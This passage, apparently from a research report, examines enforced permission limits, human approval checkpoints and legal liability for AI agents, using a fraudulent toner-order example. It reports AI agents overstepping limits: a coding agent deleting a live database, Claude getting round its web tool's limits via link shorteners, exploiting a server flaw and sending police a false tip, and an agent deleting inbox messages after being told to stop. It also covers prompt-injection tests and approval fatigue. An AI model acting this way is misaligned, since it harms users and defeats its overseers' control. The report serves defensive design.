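Progent has a language model draft the permissions and revise them as the agent learns more. Ordinary software compares each revision with the previous version, automatically applies those that add no permissions, and can hold the others until somebody approves them. In one set of tests, 6% of revisions needed approval.

The permissions an agent needs also depend on how it chooses to do the task. The purchasing agent could compare prices in three approved suppliers' catalogues, or it could search the whole web. Either plan might use every permission granted for it, but the first needs far fewer. Zhou and Zhang therefore want agents to look for an adequate plan within their existing permissions before asking for more. A firm could also grant permissions in stages, letting the agent look at catalogues first and place orders only after it has proposed a plan.

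### What enforced limits stop and what they cost

Researchers often test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted instructions. Shi and colleagues also used Agent Security Bench, a similar collection. Muruaga tested more harshly on AgentDojo by inserting the attacker's action directly into the agent's work, so the result did not depend on whether the model resisted. The table also includes a small banking test of *aiAuthZ* (2026), which checks an agent's actions on a separate machine.

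| System and test | Successful attacks without limits | Successful attacks with limits | Effect on legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent, Agent Security Bench | 70.3% | 3.9% | Little change |
| Bounded Agents, AgentDojo data theft | 75% to 100% | 0% | 8.6 to 13.9 percentage points fewer completed, across all AgentDojo tasks |
| aiAuthZ, AgentDojo banking | 0% | 0% | Completion fell from 100% to 80% |

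The Progent results come mainly from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models resist more attacks unaided, so outside limits have fewer left to prevent. With Claude Sonnet 4, Progent reduced successful attacks from 6.8% to 0.5%. In aiAuthZ's test, both models resisted every attack without help, so the limits had only a downside. A strict list of approved payees blocked a genuine first payment to someone new. That test had only 20 cases per condition, so the 20-point drop is a rough figure.

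Muruaga's smaller loss, 8.6 points, assumes a person approves actions when asked. The larger loss applies if the software refuses those actions outright. In banking, the agent completed 69% of legitimate tasks without limits and 50% under the strict setting. Few firms would accept that drop for routine payments, though some might for transfers they could not reverse.

The limits also missed some attacks. In another collection of tests, Muruaga's system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data but let through 60% of 510 attempts to do direct harm. Each successful attack needed only one action, of a kind the agent was allowed to take. A single order for worthless toner would be similar. A list of approved suppliers would have stopped all eight printer orders, and it might cause the firm little inconvenience, since a firm rarely needs a new source of toner.

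### Eight permitted orders make $40,000

All eight orders passed because the firm's limit applied to each one separately. To control the total, the software has to remember earlier orders. It should accept a new order only if:

spent + reserved + new order ≤ budget

"Reserved" means money set aside for orders that have gone out but whose result is still unknown.

Reservations matter most when several agents share a budget. Suppose $5,000 remains and two agents check the balance at the same moment. Both see enough money, and each places an order. Zhou and Zhang's solution combines checking and reserving into a single step, so the second agent finds nothing left.

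When an order times out, the supplier may already have accepted it, so the software should keep the $5,000 reserved until the supplier confirms what happened. If the agent tries again, it should reuse the order's reference number so that the supplier can recognise a duplicate. This fails if the agent instead sends the order to a different supplier, because neither supplier will see a duplicate.

Combinations of different actions can also do harm. An agent may have permission to read confidential documents and to email outsiders, so checking each action alone would not stop it from leaking a document. Muruaga's system keeps a history of the session, meaning one continuous piece of work, and refuses an action that would complete a forbidden pair. It can also forbid longer sequences, such as reading a document, copying it into an ordinary file and then sending the file to a colleague.

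### What Bounded Agents guarantees

Muruaga proves that, under certain conditions, no series of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome. Suppose an outsider can obtain a document only if the agent both reads it and sends an email, and the rules forbid doing both. Once the agent has done one, the software has a record of it and refuses the other, so no permitted series can contain both.

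The proof has three main conditions:

- For every outcome the firm wants to prevent, the rules forbid at least one pair of actions which that outcome requires.
- The software decides on requests one at a time, even if several agents are working at once.
- The rules stay the same throughout the session.

The first condition requires someone to anticipate every bad outcome and the actions that lead to it. The lists of forbidden pairs can be short, and Muruaga needed only three to nine pairs for each group of tasks. But in one test, removing a single pair raised the rate of successful data theft from 0% to 39.9%.

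Forbidding pairs of different actions would not have stopped the printer orders, because the agent repeated one kind of action. Muruaga's system also has budgets for things such as computing cost and the number of irreversible actions. None caps total dollars, but limiting the number of actions can also limit spending. In one test, the software gave an agent a budget of two transfers and blocked the third. A budget of two orders, at $5,000 each, would have limited the firm's loss to $10,000.

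However, these records cover only one session. Muruaga tested an attack that read data in one session and sent it in another, and the software did not block it. Similarly, an agent that placed one toner order in each of eight sessions could stay within a limit of two orders per session. A payment card with a daily limit would avoid this, since the card company adds up the orders from every session.

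A cumulative budget also cannot ensure that an order is sensible. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes an agent that may issue refunds up to a certain amount. A refund within that amount could still need a manager's consent, or fall in a period when the company has suspended refunds. The paper's design checks the owner's signed rules as well as the agent's permissions, and applies the strictest result. But somebody has to write those rules, and the design does not aim to resist prompt injection.

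### The limit missing at PocketOS

PocketOS lost its live database in April 2026 after a coding agent used a token from an unrelated file. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider, deleted the database and the backups stored with it. Crane complained that a token made for managing web domains could also delete live data.

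Railway replied in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token was long-lived and gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway already offered narrower tokens, including some restricted to one project or environment, but Abdelwahab conceded that its website did not make the right choice obvious.

The main thing missing was therefore a limit on the token's scope. PocketOS approved work on domains, but the token allowed much more. A token restricted to the test environment should have failed when the agent tried to delete the live database. But if the domain work involved the live system, a token for the live project might still have allowed deletion. As Abdelwahab describes them, Railway's project tokens restrict where someone can act, but not what they can do there.

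A delay would have limited the damage whichever token the agent used. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the same delay to software requests. It also recovered the database, and Abdelwahab says some backups had only appeared to be unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that both companies were working to prevent a repeat.

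### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

Six months later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour in which Claude had acted outside its intended limits. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to get round limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and that it notified each agency.

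Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most of the cases were examples of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given. The link-shortening cases show that enforced limits can have gaps too. Claude found a route that the web tool's limits did not cover.

The false police tip involved a gap in written instructions. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, and Claude used its form to say it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited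 creating accounts, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police first learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October. The police website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators, but the department called the delay unacceptable. Even a complete log does little to help a victim unless someone reviews it promptly.

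Blocking every web form would have stopped the tip, but it would also have stopped harmless tasks, since many websites use forms for searches. Anthropic instead cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### Does exceeding scope free the principal?

If an agent exceeds its scope, the principal may argue that the act was not its own. In a contract dispute, whether that argument succeeds depends heavily on what the outsider could see. Suppose the purchasing firm's own software fails to enforce a $10,000 daily limit. An honest supplier that saw only the $5,000 per-order limit on the agent's token could probably still enforce the third order, because the firm had given the agent apparent authority to place it. The supplier could not enforce a $7,000 order, because that exceeds the limit on the token.

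Even then, the firm could lose the argument by keeping the goods. Under the US agency law doctrine of ratification, a principal that knows the important facts and accepts the benefit of an unauthorised deal generally becomes bound by it. A firm that uses the toner from the $7,000 order would have to pay for it.

A human agent who makes an unauthorised deal usually has to compensate the other party, because the law treats the agent as having promised that the authority existed. Software cannot make that promise, so if a court releases the firm from the deal, an honest supplier may have nobody else to sue. This could make courts reluctant to release the firm.

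Showing that an agent exceeded its scope helps the principal even less when the harm was accidental. If the agent is a tool, its owner cannot argue that it was acting for its own purposes. Comparing the agent with an employee would not have helped PocketOS much either. Abdelwahab thinks the agent deleted the data as a step towards fixing something else, and an employee who makes a serious mistake while trying to do the job is normally still within the scope of employment. If a car rental business had sued over lost bookings, PocketOS's contract terms would have been a better defence than the claim that its agent had exceeded its authority.

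The claimant can also use the agent's act as evidence that the principal's limits were inadequate. An accident does not prove negligence by itself. Some US courts compare the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of harm without it, *P*, and the size of the loss, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if:

*B* < *P* × *L*

A $10,000 cap would have prevented $30,000 of the printer loss. If the chance of such an attack was 5% a year, the cap would be worth $1,500 a year, and a firm that could have maintained it for $200 would look careless for leaving it out. But the burden also includes the legitimate tasks the cap would block. If refused orders would cost the firm another $2,000 a year, leaving out the cap would be reasonable by this test. Figures for failed tasks, such as Muruaga's, could therefore matter to courts as well as engineers.

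A firm that relied only on written instructions would have a weak defence, since the risk that a model ignores them is well known. The defence would be weaker still if the instructions were incomplete. A firm that banned purchases and new accounts but not form submissions could hardly say that its agent broke the rules by submitting a form. It could argue that no sensible employee would invent evidence about a murder, but a claimant would reply that the firm knew it was not using an employee.

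In US federal courts, a claimant generally cannot use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove negligence, partly to avoid discouraging such improvements. Someone suing Railway could not use the delay it added after the accident for that purpose. But Railway's website already had a 48-hour delay before the accident, and a claimant could cite that delay to argue that Railway should have applied the same protection to requests from software.

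## Do human checkpoints stop harmful actions?

A spending cap blocks genuine orders as well as fraudulent ones. The purchasing firm could instead have its payment software hold any order above the cap until a person approves it. The firm would lose fewer good orders, but its protection would then depend on that person noticing the bad ones, which people in recent experiments have often failed to do.

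### Approval, monitoring and review afterwards

A human checkpoint requires a person to approve an action before the agent takes it, and software outside the agent has to enforce this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway and continued after the researcher told it to stop.

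Monitoring lets the agent keep working while someone watches and can interrupt it. This takes less effort than approving every step, but it helps only if the harm unfolds slowly. The printer orders went out ten minutes apart, so an attentive employee could have stopped the agent after two or three. Nobody could have interrupted the single request that deleted PocketOS's database.

People who monitor an agent may also watch the wrong thing. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents that used websites, some of which had manipulative designs. Participants avoided more of these designs by ending tasks whenever the agent did something unexpected. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and the web page. They often concentrated on working out what the agent was doing and missed manipulative features elsewhere on the page.

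Reviewing an action afterwards cannot prevent it, though the review may lead to a refund or a better limit. Later review suits actions that the firm can reverse. A weekly review of the printer orders would have found all eight, but only after the supplier had left with the money.

Many users combine several kinds of oversight. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers. They set limits in advance, planned tasks with the agent before it started, watched it work live, and reviewed the finished work.

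### Which actions need approval

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a checkpoint when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. It also wants designers to decide explicitly how to treat payments, deletions, passwords, changes to permissions and messages to outsiders. The main reasons for requiring approval are:

| Reason | Example | Why correcting it later may fail |
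|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Deleting a live database | The backups may disappear too |
| Money | Paying a new supplier | The supplier may vanish with the payment |
| Legal effect | Agreeing to sponsor a conference | The organisers may insist on the contract |
| Safety | Changing a patient's medicine | The patient may take it before anyone notices |
| Sensitive data | Emailing medical records | Nobody can make the recipient forget them |

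A list like this can miss an action that is harmful only because of what came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A user asks an agent to check some invoices and send only the totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal, so a person who sees only that request has no reason to refuse it.

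### When a check is worth its cost

A review is worth doing if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *r* the reviewer's catch rate (the share of harmful actions the reviewer stops) and *c* the cost of the review. The firm should check the action if:

*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*

Suppose each of an agent's payments has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, a reviewer catches 80% of the harmful ones, and each review costs $5. If a harmful payment would lose $10,000, a review prevents an average loss of 0.005 × $10,000 × 0.8 = $40, so it is worth doing. If a harmful payment would lose $500, a review prevents an average loss of only $2, which is less than it costs. Review breaks even when a harmful payment would lose $1,250.

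The chance of harm matters as much as the amount. If fraud affected 0.05% of orders from the firm's usual toner supplier and 0.5% of orders from new suppliers, checking a $5,000 order would be worth $2 for the usual supplier and $20 for a new one. The firm should then review only orders from new suppliers. Under that rule, a person would have reviewed the first fraudulent printer order.

Researchers have published similar rules. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) compares the expected loss from accepting a result immediately with the cost of review plus the loss from errors that remain after it. This gives the same answer as the formula above if the reviewer misses 20% of errors and adds none. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) has the agent decide when to ask. The agent should ask if its estimated chance of being right is below:

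1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

If a review costs $5, this threshold is 99.95% for a $10,000 loss and 99% for a $500 loss. An agent that is 99.5% confident should therefore request a review of the larger payment and make the smaller one without review. But if its confidence were inflated to 99.97%, it would make both payments without review, so the firm has to test whether the agent's confidence matches how often it is right.

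These rules are harder to apply to losses without an obvious price, such as the exposure of someone's medical history. A firm may do better to require approval for every action that could cause such a loss.

### Approval fatigue

The $40 figure assumes that the catch rate stays at 80% however many actions the reviewer sees. In practice, people who face many prompts start to approve them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. South expected this to happen with requests for consent.

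Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But Anthropic also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to a plan for the whole task than to its individual steps.

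To test for carelessness directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was examining. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

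In the $10,000 example, a check with a 17% catch rate prevents an average loss of $8.50, which is more than the $5 cost of a review. At a 5% catch rate, it prevents only $2.50, which is less than that cost. A quick click costs much less than $5, so it can look worthwhile even at 5%. But each click uses up attention that the reviewer needs later. If 50 routine prompts reduce the catch rate from 17% to 5% before a $10,000 payment comes up, checking that payment prevents $6 less in average losses.

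Anthropic's experiment probably understates how careful people are with their own work, since the testers had no real files at risk. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing manual approval with its own AI check. Still, the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and even at three times that rate they would have approved most of them.

Users of Claude Code also turn on fully automatic approval more often as they gain experience, from roughly 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among people who have used it for 750 sessions, according to Blockchain News's report on Anthropic's research. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's own account reposted by The Greek Courier, cautions that some of this increase may come from people changing the default settings to suit themselves. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9%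 of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some of them may have moved from approving actions to monitoring them rather than giving up oversight.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than other developers. The survey cannot show why, but heavier users might both hear of more incidents and face more approval prompts.

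If fatigue is strong enough, asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further action, down to a floor of 20%. The test set had 125 coding actions, most of them risky or hard to judge. When the software sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only 64% of the actions, chosen by estimated risk, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. The simulation involved no real people and the result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how large it is.

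An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the software sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer for approval, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When it sent only 26%, the reviewer stayed alert, and the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

### Automation bias

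Reviewers are prone to fatigue and also to automation bias, the excessive trust in machines that Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses. In a 1999 flight-simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people with a reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its advice even when accurate instruments showed it was wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found the bias in experts and beginners, and in teams and individuals. They concluded that training and instructions did not prevent it.

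*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents make this worse over time. It draws on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Operators get less practice as a machine does more, so they are least prepared when it fails. An employee who has not compared toner prices for two years may no longer recognize an unusual price.

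People also seem unable to tell when their own checking has failed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent to write short programs, some of which contained a defect that the automatic tests did not detect. Participants fixed 28% of these hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. In 79% of their misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Time was a better indicator of success than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they found the defect and 5.8 when they did not.

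A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants found half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a program had failed its tests. When one correct program came in between, they found only one in 11. The samples were small, but if the effect is real, an employee who catches one fraudulent order may soon become less alert.

Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 11 actions that its tasks required and seven that went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the seven on average. Not all of these actions were harmful, and the one they approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. But 35% of these people let the agent read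 private messages unrelated to its tasks.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps people reject harmful requests. They assigned each of 80 volunteers to one of four approval screens and had them judge six harmful and six legitimate requests. People who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the harmful requests. Those who also saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions approved 32.5%. Those whose screen combined the relevant facts into one statement, for example that the attachment came from the full invoices, approved 24.2%.

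The table applies the catch rates from these experiments to the earlier example of a 0.5% chance of a $10,000 loss. The experiments used very different tasks, so the rows are only loosely comparable.

| Experiment | What people checked | Catch rate | Average loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous command among routine prompts | 14% | $6.80 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden defects in finished programs, both rounds | 39% | $19.70 |
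| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | Harmful requests | 45% | $22.50 |
| Yan, approval of every action | Actions beyond the agent's tasks | 60% | $29.80 |
| Hossain and colleagues, clearest screen | Harmful requests | 76% | $37.90 |

Every check would be worth more than $5, but less than the $40 it would be worth with an 80% catch rate. The experiments also contained far more bad actions than ordinary work does. Half of the requests in Hossain's study were harmful, and a reviewer who sees only one harmful request in 200 would probably be less alert.

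### The moral crumple zone

If reviewers miss so much, a policy that relies on them may protect the organisation more than the public. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, made this argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He thinks such policies also make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Time pressure is one cause of unreliable oversight. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes his point that overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

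The overseer can then take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In this case the technology is protected at the expense of the nearest human operator, who had little control over it.

One of Elish's cases is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, thought there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had known about a recurring fault that set off the accident, and a poorly designed control room had helped mislead the operators.

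Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver bore some blame, since investigators found that a television programme had been streaming on the driver's phone. But Uber had designed a job that required watching a car drive itself for hours and reacting within seconds.

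A manager who approves an agent's actions all day is in a similar position. If the sixtieth prompt reads "Order toner, $5,000?" and doesn't mention the earlier orders, the manager has little chance of stopping the fraud, but the log will still record that the manager approved the order.

### Making checkpoints work better

The most obvious response is to use fewer, better-chosen checkpoints. Users are willing to reject Claude's plans, which suggests that one approval of a whole task can be more useful than forty approvals of its steps. A firm could also use scope limits to block actions it never wants, so that nobody has to review them.

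But cutting the number of prompts may not be enough. Yan had one group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data before the agent started. The options were "allow", "ask" and "never", and the group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw 11 prompts on average instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unnecessary actions they saw, compared with 40% for people who decided on everything. Firm "never" rules would have helped more, because software applied every one without asking again.

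Software should also not readily turn past approvals into standing rules. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

Hossain's results support a second remedy, clear previews, but most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The advantage of the joined-up statement over the full log was uncertain, with a plausible range from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to four points more. With the clearest screen, people also took 33 seconds per decision instead of 16 and approved 86% of legitimate requests instead of 92%. For a possible $10,000 loss, the higher catch rate makes each check worth about $15 more than a check with an ordinary prompt. For a $500 loss, the difference is 77 cents, which may not cover the extra time and the good requests that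 people refuse.

A preview has to be accurate as well as clear. Hossain and colleagues take its facts from a separate record of the agent's actions rather than the agent's own description, and check again if the details change after approval. But a new way of presenting an agent's work in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) made users more confident, especially when they were wrong.

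A firm can also use independent reviewers. Someone in the finance department has less reason to approve a toner order without checking it than the employee who asked for the toner. If two people each caught 60% of harmful actions and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch 84%. Their mistakes will often be related, though, because both see the same screen and each may rely on the other. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. They object that the burden now falls almost entirely on users, who must supervise the agent while doing their own work.

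AI can screen routine actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate AI check reviews risky actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. In the experiment with paid testers, this check blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Adding the human reviewers would have caught only six more.

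The AI check did somewhat worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than a user wanted, missing 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified something the user had said as permission. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a code change as consent to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. All these tests involved software work, so they are weak evidence that a similar check would have stopped the toner orders.

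False alarms limit how many actions a screen can send to people for review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that a screen that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions produces 10,000 false alarms in a million. Anthropic's check wrongly blocked 0.4%, which would be about 4,000. At that rate, if 100 of the million actions were dangerous and the screen caught 83, about one in 49 flags sent to a person would be a real danger. Claude Code avoids most of this review by having the agent look for a safer route after a block. It falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

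### Utah's prescribing pilot

A firm can also start with close supervision and relax it as evidence accumulates. Nolla Health, a Utah company, announced in October 2026 that the state had authorised a pilot of AI-written prescriptions, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The pilot lasts a year and covers only acne treatments that patients put on their skin, as Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes how the supervision changes:

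| Stage | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription before the AI can issue it |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The early stages provide less evidence of safety than they may seem to. If physicians found no mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If they found none in the first 500, it could be as high as 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physicians notice every mistake. If they notice only half, the limits double to about 6% and 1.2%.

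The weekly sample can show that the AI is getting worse, but it will rarely catch a particular mistake. If the sample covered 10% of prescriptions and the physician caught 80% of the mistakes in it, each mistake would have an 8% chance of being caught. That may be acceptable for a short list of skin treatments, since a patient who gets a rash can stop using the cream, but the same schedule would be reckless for strong painkillers. Mistakes with skin treatments can still matter, because some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy.

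The purchasing firm could copy the design by requiring human approval for its agent's first 20 orders and checking a sample of later ones. It should still require approval for the first order from any new supplier, because 20 good orders from the usual supplier are weak evidence of how an order from a new one will go. It should also return to requiring approval for every order when the developer replaces the model.

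### Should a click shift liability to the approver?

Suppose a manager at the purchasing firm had approved all eight printer orders. The approvals would help the payment company prove that the firm had authorised the orders. This is fair to the firm, because it chose the manager and designed the procedure. It would be much less fair to make the manager bear the loss.

Outsiders would usually sue the firm, not the manager. English law in theory lets an employer recover its loss from a careless employee, but employers rarely try. The manager is more likely to be dismissed than to lose a lawsuit, but dismissal would still make them the crumple zone.

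The click could also affect how the firm and the agent's developer share the loss. If the developer's screen showed only "Order toner, $5,000?", the firm could argue that its manager never had a real chance to object. That argument would fail if the screen had shown "This is the third $5,000 order today from a supplier you first used this morning". A court should ask what the approver saw, how long they had, how many other requests they had handled, and whether they were free to refuse. A log that records these facts is much better evidence than one that records only the click.

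Approvers may stop reading if their approvals carry no consequences. That is a good reason to hold them responsible for ignoring a clear warning, but not for missing information the screen left out.

Approvals may not protect the firm from a negligence claim either. Anthropic has published a catch rate of 13.6%, so a firm would struggle to argue that permission prompts alone were a reasonable precaution against a serious loss. It would have a better defence if it had tested its own reviewers, for instance by occasionally inserting fake orders that looked fraudulent and counting how many they stopped. Green thinks governments should similarly have to show evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it.

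## Do the duties settle who pays? Payments, trading and insurance

Banks and card companies have used records of approval to settle disputes for decades. Their rules set out both what a record must contain and what effect it has in a dispute. Proof that someone approved a payment can put the loss on the customer under one set of rules and on the customer's bank under another.

### Card payments

When a cardholder denies making an online purchase, the shop usually bears the loss. The cardholder's bank refunds the customer and reclaims the money from the shop's bank, which takes it from the shop, in a process called a chargeback. A shop can protect itself with 3-D Secure, a system in which the cardholder's bank checks the buyer's identity, for instance through its phone app. If the buyer passes the check, the cardholder's bank generally bears any fraud loss instead. The record of this check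 determines whether the shop or the bank pays, while US law limits the consumer's share to $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card.

Card networks have also changed who bears losses to get businesses to adopt new equipment. From October 2015, the loss from a counterfeit card used in a US shop generally fell on whichever side had not switched to chip technology. A network could do the same for agents, for instance by protecting shops from losses if they check an agent's signature.

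Suppose the payment company in the printer example issued the firm's card. The firm could complain that it never authorised the eight orders, and that dispute would depend on the tokens and logs. But it could also complain that the toner was worthless. Card networks allow chargebacks for goods that don't match their description, regardless of who authorised the purchase. If that complaint succeeded, the supplier's bank would have to return the $40,000 and, since the supplier has vanished, bear the loss.

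This seems reasonable, because the supplier's bank chose to handle its payments and could have held back some of the takings. The firm would have to complain in time, usually within about 120 days, and normally try to return the toner. A firm that had paid by bank transfer would have no similar right.

### Transfers from a business account

In US states, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code covers wires and similar business transfers. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a code from a device. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss, even if it did not authorise the payment. The customer can avoid the loss by proving that the thief did not get in through its staff or systems. A purchasing firm whose own agent sent the eight payments could not prove that they came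 from outside its systems.

Article 4A also lets a customer limit in writing which payments the bank may accept. A bank that ignores the limit loses the protection of the security procedure, but a limit known only to the customer does not have this effect. If the firm had told its bank in writing to send no more than $10,000 a day on the agent's instructions, and the bank had sent all eight payments anyway, the firm would bear the first two and the bank the other six.

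The table applies these rules to the printer orders. It includes a version in which a thief placed the orders.

| How the firm paid | What decides the dispute | Who probably bears the $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Card, and the toner was worthless | Whether the goods matched their description | The supplier's bank |
| Card, and a thief placed the orders | Whether the thief passed a 3-D Secure check | The payment company if so, otherwise the supplier's bank |
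| Wire | Whether the bank followed a reasonable security procedure | The firm |
| Wire, with a written limit of $10,000 a day | Whether the bank obeyed the limit | The firm bears $10,000 and its bank $30,000 |

### Why a correct login may not prove consent in the EU

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, PSD2, treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it. Under Article 72, when a customer denies having authorised a payment, the bank has to prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and had no technical fault. Even then, the recorded use of a card or login "shall in itself not necessarily be sufficient" to prove that the customer authorised the payment or was grossly negligent. The rule protects people whose login details have been stolen.

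Suppose a customer in Spain asks an agent to book a hotel for up to €300, and the agent books one for €900. The bank's records show a correct login. If the customer had signed a €300 limit, the signed limit would be good evidence that they had not consented to the payment, and the bank would normally have to refund them by the end of the next business day. A signed limit of €1,000 would help the bank instead. The bank could also argue that the customer was grossly negligent in giving the agent their login, but it would have to prove this.

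The purchasing firm may not have this protection, because PSD2 lets a bank and a business customer agree that Article 72 will not apply.

EU negotiators provisionally agreed in November 2025 on a Payment Services Regulation to replace much of PSD2. The European Commission's original proposal kept the rule about recorded authentication, as Article 55. It also required banks to refund consumers who were tricked into approving payments by a fraudster posing as the bank's staff, so proof of approval would no longer settle who pays in those cases.

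PSD2 also regulates payment initiation services, which are outside companies that start payments from a customer's bank account. They must have a licence, and either professional indemnity insurance or a comparable guarantee. If a payment made through one of them was unauthorised, the customer's bank refunds the customer first. The outside company must then prove that its own part of the payment worked properly, or compensate the bank. An agent company working under these rules would have a legal identity, a duty to prove what it did, and insurance to pay for mistakes. However, many personal agents log in with the customer's password instead.

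### Signed mandates for agents' purchases

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an attempt to give agent purchases better evidence than a login. Google announced it in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations. It uses three signed records, called mandates:

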